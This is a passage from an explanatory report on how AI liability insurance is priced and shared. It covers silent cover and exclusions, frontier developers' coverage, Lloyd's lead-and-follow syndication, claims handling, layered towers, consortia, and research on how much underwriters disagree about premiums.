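# Sharing AI liability among many insurers: how syndication works and what it does to disagreement about price

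## AI liability and the two ways of sharing it

Liability insurance pays for harm that the policyholder does to somebody else. A company that builds or uses an AI system may owe money to a customer, competitor or stranger whom the system has harmed, and an insurer will take over part of that debt for a yearly fee. When the possible debt is very large, one insurer seldom wants all of it. Insurers at Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of capital providers called syndicates decide which risks to accept, usually divide the policy. Each insurer takes a percentage at a price that one of them, the lead, has negotiated.

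When twenty insurers share an AI company's policy in this way, at one price, they may agree about the risk less than it appears. An insurer that thinks a claim very unlikely and one that thinks the price only just worth taking will sign the same document, while an insurer that thought the price absurd will not sign at all. Even if all twenty did agree about the risk, they could be wrong, since they may all have relied on the same thin evidence. And even a correct estimate leaves open what happens when one fault produces claims on hundreds of policies that the same insurers share. Each insurer then owes a small share of every loss at the same time.

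### What goes into a premium

The premium, or price of the policy, starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of a claim multiplied by its size. If a company has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, the expected loss is $1 million a year. No insurer would sell the policy for that, because claims would, on average, use up the whole premium. Insurers add an extra charge, called a loading, to cover running costs, a return for the investors whose capital backs the policy, and the possibility that the 1 in 100 estimate is wrong.

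Capital can easily be the biggest of these. An insurer that sold only this one policy would need $100 million available, and if its investors want 8% a year for tying up the money, the loading is $8 million on an expected loss of $1 million. An insurer with 1,000 such policies, all independent of one another, expects ten claims a year, costing $1 billion, and has less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting more than twenty. Premiums cover the first ten claims, and $1 billion of capital covers the next ten. At 8%, that capital costs $80,000 a policy, a hundredth of the charge for the single policy, because the losses are independent.

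That saving disappears if the estimate is wrong. If the true chance is 4 in 100, the same insurer faces about forty claims a year, or $4 billion, with roughly $2 billion to pay them. Bad luck on one policy tends to be offset by good luck on another, but a mistaken probability affects all 1,000 at once. So an insurer that distrusts its estimate has good reason to charge far more than the estimate implies, or to decline to offer cover. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, says that available capital limits capacity, the amount of risk that insurers can bear, and that volatile losses use up capacity by requiring larger buffers. In cyber insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), highly correlated losses lead insurers to withdraw or charge a prohibitive price.

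Insurers have other tools besides price. A limit caps what the insurer will pay, and the policyholder bears any loss above it. An exclusion removes a whole kind of loss from the policy. Reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves, passes part of the risk to another company, which will have its own views on what the original policy should exclude.

### Why AI liability is hard to price

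AI insurers have very few past claims from which to estimate future ones, whereas car insurers have millions. EconoFact, a site on which economists explain policy questions, gives the lack of reliable incident data as one reason why insurers doubt that they could cover large AI losses. The most detailed account of the American market is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. It cites a count by Testudo Global in which US suits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Testudo sells AI cover, so it has an interest in the subject. A count of suits is also a poor substitute for a loss history, because insurers need to know how many suits succeed and what they cost.

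The law does not yet give underwriters much help in pricing AI liability. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over the books on which it had trained its models, which EconoFact describes as the largest copyright settlement in history. The settlement shows underwriters how large a loss can be, but it gives them no legal rule to apply to the next case. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faces a copyright suit from the New York Times and a group of authors, and another suit from the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot. To price the risk of such suits, an underwriter has to guess whether courts will hold the developer responsible and, if so, how much they will award. Causation is also unclear. The law firm DAC Beachcroft asks whether an AI system that finds the weak point used in a cyberattack has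 "caused" the loss or merely contributed to it, and the answer may affect how a policy's wording applies.

AI products also change quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that pricing models built on past claims will always lag behind, because the length of task that an AI agent can finish without help doubles roughly every four months. By the time the courts resolve a claim, hardly anyone still runs the system that led to it. Trout and colleagues also think that the worst incidents are becoming more serious. In 2022 chatbots were inventing refund policies, and by 2025 families were bringing wrongful-death suits. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover and would benefit if insurers replaced claims histories with the kind of technical testing the paper recommends. The argument about outdated claims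 data still seems right, and it does not depend on the exact doubling time.

CSIS puts the most weight on a different obstacle: insurers do not know which models a policyholder runs, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. They therefore cannot price moral hazard (the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss) or adverse selection (the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the keenest buyers). Insurers use the nine criteria of the Berliner framework to judge whether a risk is insurable. CSIS finds that generative AI fails three of them outright (the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses, and the information available to insurers) and meets most of the others only with difficulty.

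Two competent underwriters could assess the same AI company in good faith and reach premiums that differ severalfold, and neither would have a claims record to correct the other.

### Silent cover, exclusions and specialist policies

Insurers took on most of the AI liability they carry today unintentionally. They wrote their general liability, professional liability and cyber policies without generative AI in mind, and the wordings neither name it nor exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. DAC Beachcroft finds that most cyber wordings are silent. CSIS says that people in the market generally agree such policies do cover AI, though such agreement tends to weaken after a large claim. *How AI is testing insurance cover and claims handling* (Jones, 2026) discusses the gaps that AI is exposing in existing cover. Jones writes as chief executive of the International Underwriting Association,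 which represents London insurers outside Lloyd's.

Silent cover can produce a uniform price without any shared judgement of the risk. Twenty insurers who share a policy that does not mention AI all charge nothing extra for it, because none of them set a price for AI.

There is some evidence that underwriters have not caught up. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and compare it with another in which only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The gap is only suggestive, because the surveys had different questions and respondents, and a firm could manage a simple chatbot adequately without having any plan for agents.

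Insurers have begun to exclude AI liability from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms that many American insurers use, introduced standard exclusions for generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to attach them. On 23 April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS, which cites that report, adds that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during 2026.

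The 80% is the share of requests that regulators approved. It doesn't directly measure how many policies now exclude AI, because an insurer may get permission and not use it yet. CSIS describes the filings as a way of "securing the option". Insurers are taking up that option, though. In November, Lucas (2026) told insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most of their clients had not checked.

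Many in the industry see cyber insurance as the precedent. There too, insurers carried silent exposure, then excluded it, then sold it back as a separate product. According to Semafor, insurers mispriced cyber risk in the 2010s and took heavy losses before they raised premiums and narrowed cover. CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature. AI may not follow the same course, and Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* suggests that the approach insurers took to cyber may not work again.

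Insurers do sell separate AI products, which the trade calls "affirmative" cover because the policy names AI and covers it. Lloyd's syndicates back Testudo and the AI specialist Armilla, whose backers include Chaucer's syndicate. The reinsurer Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. CFC, a specialist underwriter, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC also added it to its intellectual property policy in September. Days earlier, the Lloyd's insurer Beazley had introduced an added page setting out how its cyber policy treats AI-related attacks. *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (Insurance Age, 2026) describes this page as a "clarifying endorsement".

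These launches are narrow in scope. Beazley's endorsement concerns attacks in which AI plays a part, which is a very different risk from a company's own model injuring thousands of people. The sums are also small. CSIS reports that limits on specialist AI policies reach at most $25–50 million per policyholder, so a buyer would have to collect the full limit on between thirty and sixty such policies to match Anthropic's copyright settlement. The practical case for sharing is that a large limit needs many insurers if none will put up more than $50 million.

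### What the developers have

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have the largest exposures and publish little about their insurance. The best-known figure for OpenAI comes from an October 2025 Financial Times report, relayed by Insurance Journal (2025). People familiar with the policy said that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while another person said the amount was significantly lower. All of them agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from a run of multibillion-dollar claims. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, told the newspaper that insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for model providers. Other sources often repeat the $300 million figure without mentioning the dispute. It is better treated as an upper limit, and it is more than a year old.

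OpenAI had also considered self-insurance, which means setting aside investors' money to meet claims, and had discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself. A captive keeps the money separate and can give the firm access to the reinsurance market. On its own, it adds no outside capital and no outside opinion on the price, because the firm sets its own price.

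Anthropic has had to disclose more because it is selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company told investors its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a broader warning that paying for a catastrophic incident may be beyond the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate".

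Companies write the risk section of a prospectus broadly because shareholders can sue over a danger it left out. The warning is therefore not a measurement of what insurers could pay, although it fits with what Kalinich had said a year earlier. It also describes two problems that need different remedies. Twenty insurers together might have the capacity that no single insurer has, but dividing the policy among more insurers will not help if the whole industry lacks capacity.

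The copyright settlement has already tested this cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports from the filing that insurance did not pay the full $1.5 billion. CSIS implies that the whole sum came from Anthropic's balance sheet, while Semafor and EconoFact say that part of it did, and EconoFact adds that the split is unclear. Sellers also notes that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to bear certain losses of other parties with no upper limit. CSIS describes a market in which AI vendors cap their liability and leave the remaining risk with their customers. An uncapped indemnity instead moves risk to the developer for the claims it covers.

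### Many insurers or many developers

There are two ways to share a liability of this size. In syndication, many insurers divide one company's risk. In a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders, several developers would share each other's liability.

Suppose a developer causes a $1 billion loss, and its policy limit is high enough to cover it. If twenty insurers each hold 5% of the policy, each pays $50 million and the developer's rivals pay nothing. If the developer and four rivals had instead formed a mutual with equal shares and no outside reinsurance, each of the five would pay $200 million, including the four that didn't cause the loss.

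The mutual does not lower anyone's expected cost. If each of the five developers has an independent 1% chance of a $1 billion loss each year, each pays an average of $10 million a year with or without the mutual. A developer on its own has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. In the mutual, it has nearly a 5% chance of owing $200 million or more, and it owes the full $1 billion only if all five have a loss in the same year. That is almost impossible if the losses are independent, but less so if the developers have similar methods and weak points.

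The two arrangements also raise different questions about price. Insurers in a syndicated policy bring capital from outside the AI industry and can leave the next year, so they are free to act on their private view of the price. Developers in a mutual would know far more about the technology, but they would be judging competitors and would have to agree on what a careful member should pay compared with a careless one. The two arrangements can be combined, since a mutual can buy reinsurance that a panel of insurers then divides.

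Lloyd's syndicates already back specialist AI policies on a small scale. For the very large liabilities of frontier developers, neither of two detailed plans from 2026 recommends a Lloyd's-style consortium, in which many insurers would take stated shares of a developer's liability at one negotiated price. Trout and colleagues believe that cover for businesses using AI agents could reach limits in the billions by 2030 through "towers", stacks of policies in which each starts to pay when the one below runs out. They want insurers to cooperate on incident data, catastrophe models, testing standards and contract wording. These are inputs to a price, which each insurer would still set for itself. For the most extreme losses, they mention a mutual for frontier developers as one possibility, along with catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support. For catastrophic losses, CSIS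 recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop modelled on the American law for nuclear accidents.

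## How Lloyd's divides one risk among many insurers

Lloyd's is a market, not an insurer, so a company that buys "a Lloyd's policy" buys it from the syndicates that have signed it. Members, who may be companies or individuals, supply the capital and join one or more syndicates. Each syndicate has a managing agent, a firm that employs the underwriters, chooses the risks and handles claims. The Corporation of Lloyd's supervises the managing agents, reviews how much capital each syndicate needs and sets the rules on claims. Insurers outside Lloyd's, known as the company market, often take shares of the same policies.

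The Lloyd's Market Association's *Lead and Follow in the Lloyd's and London Market* traces the custom of following a lead to the seventeenth-century coffee house where Lloyd's began. Retired merchants there priced voyages along their old trading routes, and underwriters who did not know those routes took shares on the merchants' terms. Sharing still lets insurers try unfamiliar risks. In PLUS's *Why Lloyd's*, a podcast for people in professional liability insurance, the broker Alice Budge gives AI as an example of a risk that underwriters can try in small amounts because others are on the policy with them.

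### Placing a $100 million policy

Suppose an AI developer wants $100 million of liability cover for the coming year. It goes to a broker, who acts for the buyer and draws up a slip, a document that sets out the cover and the limit and records each insurer's share. The broker then asks a few potential lead underwriters for quotes. Several brokers told the Lloyd's Market Association that three to five quoting leads are usually enough in any one specialism, provided company insurers also compete. Other people in the market wanted ten to fifteen, but a frontier AI developer might struggle to find three.

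The developer accepts one quote, and the underwriter who gave it becomes the lead. The lead settles the premium and the wording with the broker and enters its own line, or share of the risk, say 15%. The broker then takes the slip to possible followers, and each decides whether to take a share at the lead's price and how large a share. A respected follower can sometimes get the terms changed, although some of the association's interviewees thought the "influential follower" was a myth that underwriters tell themselves. Followers don't always charge the lead's price. In aviation, for instance, they often take their shares at a discount or a surcharge to it.

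Say the price is attractive and the lines add up to 130%. The developer needs only 100%, so the broker divides every line by 1.3, which the market calls signing down. The lead's 15% becomes 11.54%, and a follower's 10% becomes 7.69%. The insurers split both premiums and claims according to these final shares. If the premium is $5 million, the lead receives about $577,000 before the broker's commission, instead of the $750,000 a 15% share would have earned. If the developer later has an insured loss of $40 million, the lead pays about $4.6 million and the follower about $3.1 million.

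Signing down is sometimes uneven. Leads tend to keep more of what they wrote, and when capital is plentiful, brokers make the deepest cuts to the followers who are easiest to replace. If the broker let this lead keep its full 15%, the other lines, which total 115%, would have to shrink to fit the remaining 85%, and the follower's 10% would become 7.39%. On the same $40 million loss, the lead would pay $6 million and the follower just under $3 million.

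An underwriter who expects signing down has a reason to write a bigger line than it wants. To end up with 10% of a slip that reaches 130%, it has to write 13%. If the other insurers take less than expected and the slip reaches only 100%, it keeps the full 13% and could owe $13 million instead of the $10 million it had planned for.

A slip can also be undersubscribed. If the lines add up to only 70%, the broker has to find more insurers or offer better terms, or the developer carries the other 30% itself. A shortfall seems likelier than oversubscription for a frontier developer that wants a very large limit, since OpenAI's broker described a lack of capacity for model providers in 2025.

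### What the lead does, and what it gets for it

Followers in the open market rely on the lead mainly for the structure of the cover, the wording and the handling of claims. They rely on its judgement of the risk to varying degrees. They pay the lead no fee, but it benefits indirectly because it sets a price and terms that suit its own portfolio, sees more business from brokers and loses less of its line to signing down. Nearly all the insurers the Lloyd's Market Association interviewed opposed open-market fees for leads. One worry was that a lead paid for its judgement might become legally liable to followers if that judgement was bad.

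An insurer can be first on the slip without shaping the policy. In the association's 2025 survey, insurers reported leading an average of 43% of their business by premium. The association thinks much of this is "capacity leading", in which an insurer heads the slip for a small or remote part of the cover and has little say over the terms. This is an outside judgement based largely on interviews, but the brokers interviewed had no obvious reason to flatter or belittle particular underwriters, while insurers have a reason to call themselves leaders.

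Individual underwriters' reputations may matter more in AI liability than in most other lines. The association reports that the "big name" underwriter is in decline across most of the market because a lead now needs the backing of a whole institution. It makes an exception for niche lines with little claims history, such as nuclear, where followers still give a lot of weight to named individuals. AI liability also has little claims history, so if followers treat it like nuclear, a handful of underwriters could set the terms for most of the market.

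### How one or two insurers settle a claim for everyone

The developer's $40 million claim goes into an electronic file that every syndicate on the policy can see, but only the lead, and sometimes one other syndicate, has to respond. Under the *Guidance on the Lloyd's Claims Lead Arrangements* (2023), the lead's managing agent first classifies the claim as standard or complex. It decides a standard claim alone. On a complex claim, it must agree with the managing agent of a second syndicate, which the slip normally names in advance. Their decision to pay, refuse or settle binds all the other Lloyd's syndicates on the policy.

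A liability claim is first classed as complex if the amount sought from the Lloyd's syndicates is likely to reach £1 million, whatever the lead thinks the claim is really worth. Smaller claims also count as complex if they involve a dispute with the policyholder over cover, a demand for damages beyond the policy's limit, or an allegation that the insurers breached regulations. A large claim stops being complex if the two managing agents conclude that a second opinion would add nothing, and they must then hand it back to the lead alone.

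Lloyd's *Broker questions and answers* says that around 85% of claims on shared policies need only one decision-maker, but that figure dates from when the usual threshold was £250,000. The threshold has since risen, so the proportion is probably higher now. Once a claim is agreed, a central accounting system takes each syndicate's share from its bank account and sends the broker a single payment.

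Letting the lead and the second syndicate decide claims is very convenient for the policyholder, but followers give up a decision that could matter as much as the price. DAC Beachcroft's question about whether an AI system "caused" a loss or merely contributed to it has no settled answer, and twenty underwriters might read the same wording in several ways. A follower is bound by the decision even if it disagrees, so it may have to pay its 7.69% of a claim it would have refused, or join in refusing one it would have paid.

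Followers have some protection. The managing agents who decide a claim must use the care of a reasonably competent managing agent and act in the interests of every syndicate they represent. If they cannot, for example because of a conflict of interest, they must step aside and the next syndicate in line takes over. They also need the followers' agreement before they make a payment the policy doesn't require, cancel the policy from the start, or pay to be released from it. A follower harmed by a badly handled claim can seek compensation from the managing agent responsible, but Lloyd's *Limits of liability* caps the amount and excludes lost profits.

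These rules cover only the Lloyd's syndicates on a policy. If company insurers hold, say, 40% of the developer's slip, the Lloyd's lead has no power under the rules to decide the claim for them. The policy has to specify separately who decides it for those insurers.

### If one insurer cannot pay

Suppose the follower with 7.69% of the policy fails before paying its $3.1 million. The others pay their $36.9 million and owe nothing more, because each insurer's liability is several. The standard wording in Law Insider's *SEVERAL LIABILITY CLAUSE Sample Clauses* limits each insurer's liability to the proportion it has underwritten. An older, shorter version, the *Several Liabilities Clause* (2007), applies the same limit when a co-insurer fails to pay "for any reason". The developer still owes its victims the full $40 million, so it has to pay the missing $3.1 million itself or recover it from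 the failed insurer.

A Lloyd's syndicate divides liability again among its members. Law Insider's *Subscribing insurer Sample Clauses* states that each member is liable only for its own part of the syndicate's line. If a member with 40% of the syndicate in this example ran out of money, about $1.2 million would go unpaid, and the other members would have no duty to cover it.

Policyholders at Lloyd's have a further protection that customers of an ordinary group of insurers lack. Lloyd's calls it the chain of security. Lloyd's' *Capital structure* gives the amounts at the end of 2025:

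| Source of money | 31 December 2025 | Whose claims it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Syndicate assets, including premiums that managing agents hold in trust | £95,297 million | Claims on that syndicate's policies |
| Members' funds at Lloyd's | £31,132 million | Claims against the member that deposited them |
| Central Fund | £3,202 million | Claims that any member cannot pay, at the discretion of the Council of Lloyd's |
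| Callable layer, which Lloyd's can collect from members | £2,997 million | The same as the Central Fund |

The central layer also includes £362 million belonging to the Corporation and £298 million of subordinated debt, which is borrowing that ranks behind policyholders' claims.

Much of the £95 billion backs claims that syndicates already expect to pay, while the members' funds cover unexpectedly bad results. Each managing agent estimates how much its syndicate would need to survive all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes, counting losses until the syndicate has paid every claim rather than only over the next year. Lloyd's reviews the estimate and adds 35% to set the amount that members must provide.

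This standard is demanding, but it depends on an accurate estimate of the worst 0.5% of outcomes. A managing agent can check that estimate against a long record for car insurance or North Atlantic hurricanes, but not for a widely used AI model that fails everywhere in the same week. The extra 35% helps if the estimate is somewhat too low, but does little if it is too low by a factor of four.

In the example, the failed follower's share of the loss would come first from the syndicate's assets and then from the funds of the members concerned. The funds of the syndicate's other members could not be used. If there were still a gap, the Council could decide to pay it from the Central Fund. Liability under the policy is several, but this last step makes it partly mutual because the Central Fund belongs to the whole market. Members of a syndicate that had considered the AI policy and declined it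 would therefore help pay for the loss.

A fund of £3.2 billion could easily cover a gap of $3.1 million. But the fund is about a tenth the size of the members' own deposits, so it can cover shortfalls at a few members much more easily than at many at once. Members did run short together after the reinsurance losses of the 1980s.

### Shares and layers

An insurer with 10% of the developer's $100 million policy pays 10% of every loss, from the first dollar to the last. The market calls this a quota share. Brokers can also split the cover horizontally, into layers that pay one after another. The developer might buy a primary policy for the first $10 million of any loss, a second for the next $40 million and a third for the $50 million above that. Together, the three policies form a tower like those that Trout and colleagues expect for businesses that use AI agents.

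The table shows who would pay for three different losses. It compares an insurer that holds 10% of all three layers with one that holds 20% of the top layer and nothing else.

| | $5 million loss | $40 million loss | $100 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary layer, first $10 million | $5 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Middle layer, next $40 million | 0 | $30 million | $40 million |
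| Top layer, next $50 million | 0 | 0 | $50 million |
| Insurer with 10% of all three layers | $0.5 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Insurer with 20% of the top layer only | 0 | 0 | $10 million |

Both insurers can lose at most $10 million, but they have taken on different risks. The insurer in the top layer pays nothing until a loss passes $50 million, so it will probably go many years without a claim. It needs to know how likely a disaster is, which is the hardest thing to estimate about AI. The insurer with a share of every layer also needs to know how often small losses occur.

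Several insurers usually divide each layer by percentage. Each layer has its own slip and can have its own lead and price. The insurer that leads the primary layer normally has the closest contact with the policyholder. The Lloyd's Market Association treats leadership of a small layer high up the tower as a weak sign of influence, although a very large upper layer can need a strong lead too. Its example of such a layer is an energy policy that pays up to £200 million of losses above the first £50 million.

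A tower also changes who settles the claim. In the example, a $40 million loss reaches two layers, so two leads may have to decide whether their policies cover it. Where several slips share one layer on much the same terms, Lloyd's tells their leads to try to agree on a single lead for the claim. That helps within a layer, but the leads of the primary and middle layers could still disagree about what an AI system caused.

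### Agreements that commit insurers in advance

The $100 million placement above is an open-market placement, in which the broker brings a particular risk to each insurer and each decides whether to sign. Insurers can also agree in advance to be bound by someone else's decision.

In a consortium, several syndicates authorise one of them, the leader, to accept a defined kind of risk for all of them in fixed proportions. The leader prices each policy and carries out the compliance checks, and the others pay it a fee. Lloyd's model *Consortium Agreement* lists each syndicate's share in a table. It also provides that the syndicates are not partners and that their liability is several, so a syndicate bound by the leader's decisions is still not liable for the other members' debts.

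A consortium lets brokers get a much larger line from a single conversation. If a leader and four followers have each agreed to put up $10 million, the leader can offer $50 million of the developer's cover on the spot. Consortia led by underwriters grew from 3% of Lloyd's premiums in 2017 to 7% in 2024, according to the Lloyd's Market Association. Its interviewees saw the most room for growth in technical niches that need large lines, such as data centres and small nuclear reactors. AI liability fits that description, though they did not name it. Some brokers are less enthusiastic because they think a consortium leader who assembles the other insurers is doing the broker's job.

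In a broker facility, the broker assembles a group of insurers that agrees to take a set share of many of the broker's placements, within limits on the kind and size of risk. The insurer that leads the facility mostly judges the portfolio as a whole and whether the broker is sending it a fair mix of business, so it may know very little about any one AI developer in the portfolio.

Coverholders are firms that can issue policies on behalf of syndicates without consulting them on each one. A contract called a binding authority sets out what the coverholder may insure and for how much. According to Budge, there are more than 4,000 coverholders worldwide. The lead syndicate on the contract designs the limits, rules on cases that fall outside them and monitors the coverholder's results, while the followers only provide capital. The arrangement suits a firm that knows how to test AI systems but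 has no capital of its own.

A consortium or coverholder can also take a line on an open-market policy, which makes the slip harder to read. Suppose nine syndicates appear on the developer's slip and five of them came in through one consortium. All nine owe money after a loss, but only five underwriters, the consortium's leader and those at the other four syndicates, looked at the developer and decided to accept the risk. Under the claims rules, of a consortium's members, only the leader can serve as the lead or second syndicate on a claim. When the consortium's leader is the lead syndicate, the second opinion therefore has to come from outside the consortium.

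### The Product Innovation Facility

Lloyd's underwriters have already set up one consortium whose remit includes AI. Insurance Journal's *Chubb, Hiscox, Tokio, Other Lloyd's Underwriters Form Innovation Facility* (2019) reported its launch on 26 June 2019. Underwriters from twelve firms, including Beazley, Chaucer and Tokio Marine Kiln, put up £53 million (then $67.5 million) to develop insurance for new and unusual risks. Lloyd's launch statement, *Lloyd's underwriters team up to insure the uninsurable*, listed "mishaps caused by artificial intelligence" among these risks, alongside intangible assets and supply chains. The members agreed to back one another's ideas with their capital, so an underwriter with a new product would not have to persuade followers from scratch.

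The facility grew quickly. Insurance Insider's *Lloyd's innovation facility doubles capacity to £100mn* reported that 24 syndicates had joined what it called a consortium. But its capacity was still small for AI liability. Even if the original £53 million had all gone to one policy, it would have covered only about two-thirds of the $100 million in the example above.

The facility's first product protected hotels' profits, according to Insurance Insider's *Lloyd's product innovation facility launches parametric hotel cover*. It was a parametric policy, which pays a set amount when a measurable event occurs, so nobody has to work out the actual loss. In January 2022 the facility became the Product Launchpad, with 25 members and £150 million of capacity. Lloyd's (2022) announced the change and named two successes, a parametric policy for cloud outages and cover against the theft of cryptocurrency.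 None of these three products insures liability for harm an AI system causes to other people.

Few companies were asking for AI cover in 2019, when ChatGPT was more than three years away, so it would be too harsh to call this a failure to insure AI. But the facility is weak evidence that Lloyd's can already pool AI liability. The underwriters had capital, a mandate that named AI and a group of followers who had agreed to help, yet the products that Lloyd's chose to celebrate covered losses that are much easier to define. An insurer can readily establish whether a cloud service is down, whereas an AI liability claim can take years of argument about who caused what.

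The Launchpad has since become a broader and looser group. Lloyd's now describes it as a panel of innovation specialists from more than 35 of the market's insurers, and its scope still includes new technologies. Businesses pitch their products to the panel, whose underwriters "can then follow up individually". An AI firm that seeks cover there may find several interested insurers, but persuading one will not necessarily commit the rest.

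## What happens to disagreement about price on a shared policy

Pricing divergence is the spread among the premiums that insurers would require for the same risk if each priced it separately. A shared policy with a single price hides most of this spread.

### Why insurers want different premiums

Suppose two insurers are pricing a policy that pays up to $25 million, about the size of the specialist AI policies now on sale. Both think there is a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, so both put the expected loss at $250,000. The first insurer has a broad mix of other business. It sets aside $2.5 million of capital for the policy and pays its investors 8% on that, so it needs a premium of $450,000 before running costs. The second already insures a lot of AI companies. It sets aside $5 million and pays 10%, so it needs $750,000. Their premiums differ by $300,000 even though they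 agree about the risk.

Most other reasons for divergence involve the risk itself. One insurer may have tested the developer's model while another has only read the application form. Two insurers with the same facts may use different pricing models, one built from past lawsuits and the other adapted from cyber claims. Insurers also differ in how much they add to the price when they are unsure of a probability. Some divergence is due to chance, since the same underwriter might have reached a different figure on another day, and a colleague at the same insurer might have disagreed with both.

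A low quote can come from cheap capital or from a careless estimate of the risk. The insurer can safely charge less than its rivals only in the first case, and a buyer who sees only the quotes can't tell which case it is.

### The noise audit

*Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes the best-known measurement of chance variation, a study of insurance underwriters. The book defines "noise" as unwanted variation among judgments that ought to be the same. Insurance Thought Leadership dates the study to 2015 and says 48 underwriters at a large insurer took part. The company's own staff wrote realistic cases, and each underwriter set premiums for them independently. In an interview excerpted by Conversable Economist, Kahneman says the cases were routine for these specialists and concerned cover for financial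 firms against fraud.

The researchers measured disagreement by picking two underwriters at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. If one asks for $9,500 and the other for $16,700, the difference is $7,200, the average is $13,100, and the gap is 55%. The median gap in the study was also 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). The insurer's executives had expected about 10%, which was also the median answer when the researchers asked 828 executives from various industries. Because the 55% compares random pairs, the gap between the lowest and highest premiums among all 48 underwriters must have been at least as large, and was probably much larger.

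An earlier article, *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), describes similar audits at two financial firms, where professionals spent about half a day valuing two to four cases. Everyone at a firm did the exercise on the same day, and nobody knew that it was about consistency. The average gap was 48% among about 70 people at one firm and 60% among about 50 at the other. People with five or more years on the job disagreed about as much as everyone else. The article doesn't identify the firms, and one of them may be the insurer in the book, so these results can't be counted as separate confirmation.

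In *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Kahneman says experience doesn't help underwriters because they never find out whether they set the right premium, yet they grow more confident as they begin to agree with their own past decisions. "Never" seems too strong for car insurance, where insurers see thousands of claims, but it fits AI liability much better.

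The audit covers one kind of insurance at one company, and no money depended on the answers. Its underwriters presumably used similar guidelines and had the same cost of capital, since they shared an employer. The study is therefore a fairly clean measure of noise, but it leaves out most of the other reasons rival insurers differ. The gap between two rivals pricing AI liability could well be wider than 55%, but the audit does not show by how much.

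### What doubt adds to a premium

Insurers charge more for a risk when they are unsure of its probability. Economists call this uncertainty ambiguity, and they call an insurer ambiguity-averse if it charges more for a 1% risk when that estimate is doubtful than when it is well established. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports three postal surveys in which insurance professionals in the United States priced hypothetical risks.

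In one survey, actuaries priced a warranty covering 100,000 computers for a part that cost $100 to repair. Each part had a 1% chance of failure, so the expected cost was $1 a computer. When failures were independent, the median actuary wanted about $1.05 a computer if the 1% was well established and $2 if it was doubtful. When either every part would fail or none would, the median prices were about $1.22 and $11, so doubt raised the price about ninefold. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, so that multiple is imprecise. The all-or-nothing case is a lot like insuring a developer whose single model runs inside thousands of products.

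Underwriters answered similarly. One case was liability for a leaking underground tank, with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, or an expected loss of $10,000. Their average answers implied a premium of $17,500 when experts agreed on the probability and the size of the loss, $27,000 when experts disagreed about the probability, and $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain too.

These extra charges can compound inside a single company. One actuary multiplied the premium by a "conf factor" of 1.25 when the probability was doubtful. If an underwriter doesn't know about that adjustment and adds another 25%, the price ends up 56% above the original premium. Two insurers with identical estimates could then quote very different prices because one of them charged for its doubts twice.

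Only 9% of the reinsurers who received the survey sent back usable answers, so Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed some. The reinsurers said they would probably charge more to cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact or couldn't judge how good their information was. Experts disagree about AI liability, and CSIS's main complaint was that insurers don't know which models a policyholder runs or whether its safeguards exist. If the reinsurers meant what they said, this lack of information would lead them to refuse, and their refusals would not appear in a list of quoted prices.

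A later experiment tried to separate the effect of disagreement among experts from that of shared vagueness. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals to price cover for houses against flood, hurricane and fire, each of which would cost the insurer $100,000 if it caused damage. Each participant saw a different kind of forecast for each hazard. For one hazard, two modelling firms both put the chance of damage at 1%. For another, both put it between 0.5% and 2%. For the third, one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%. Compared with the agreed 1%, premiums were on average 25% higher when the firms gave the same range and 30% higher when they disagreed.

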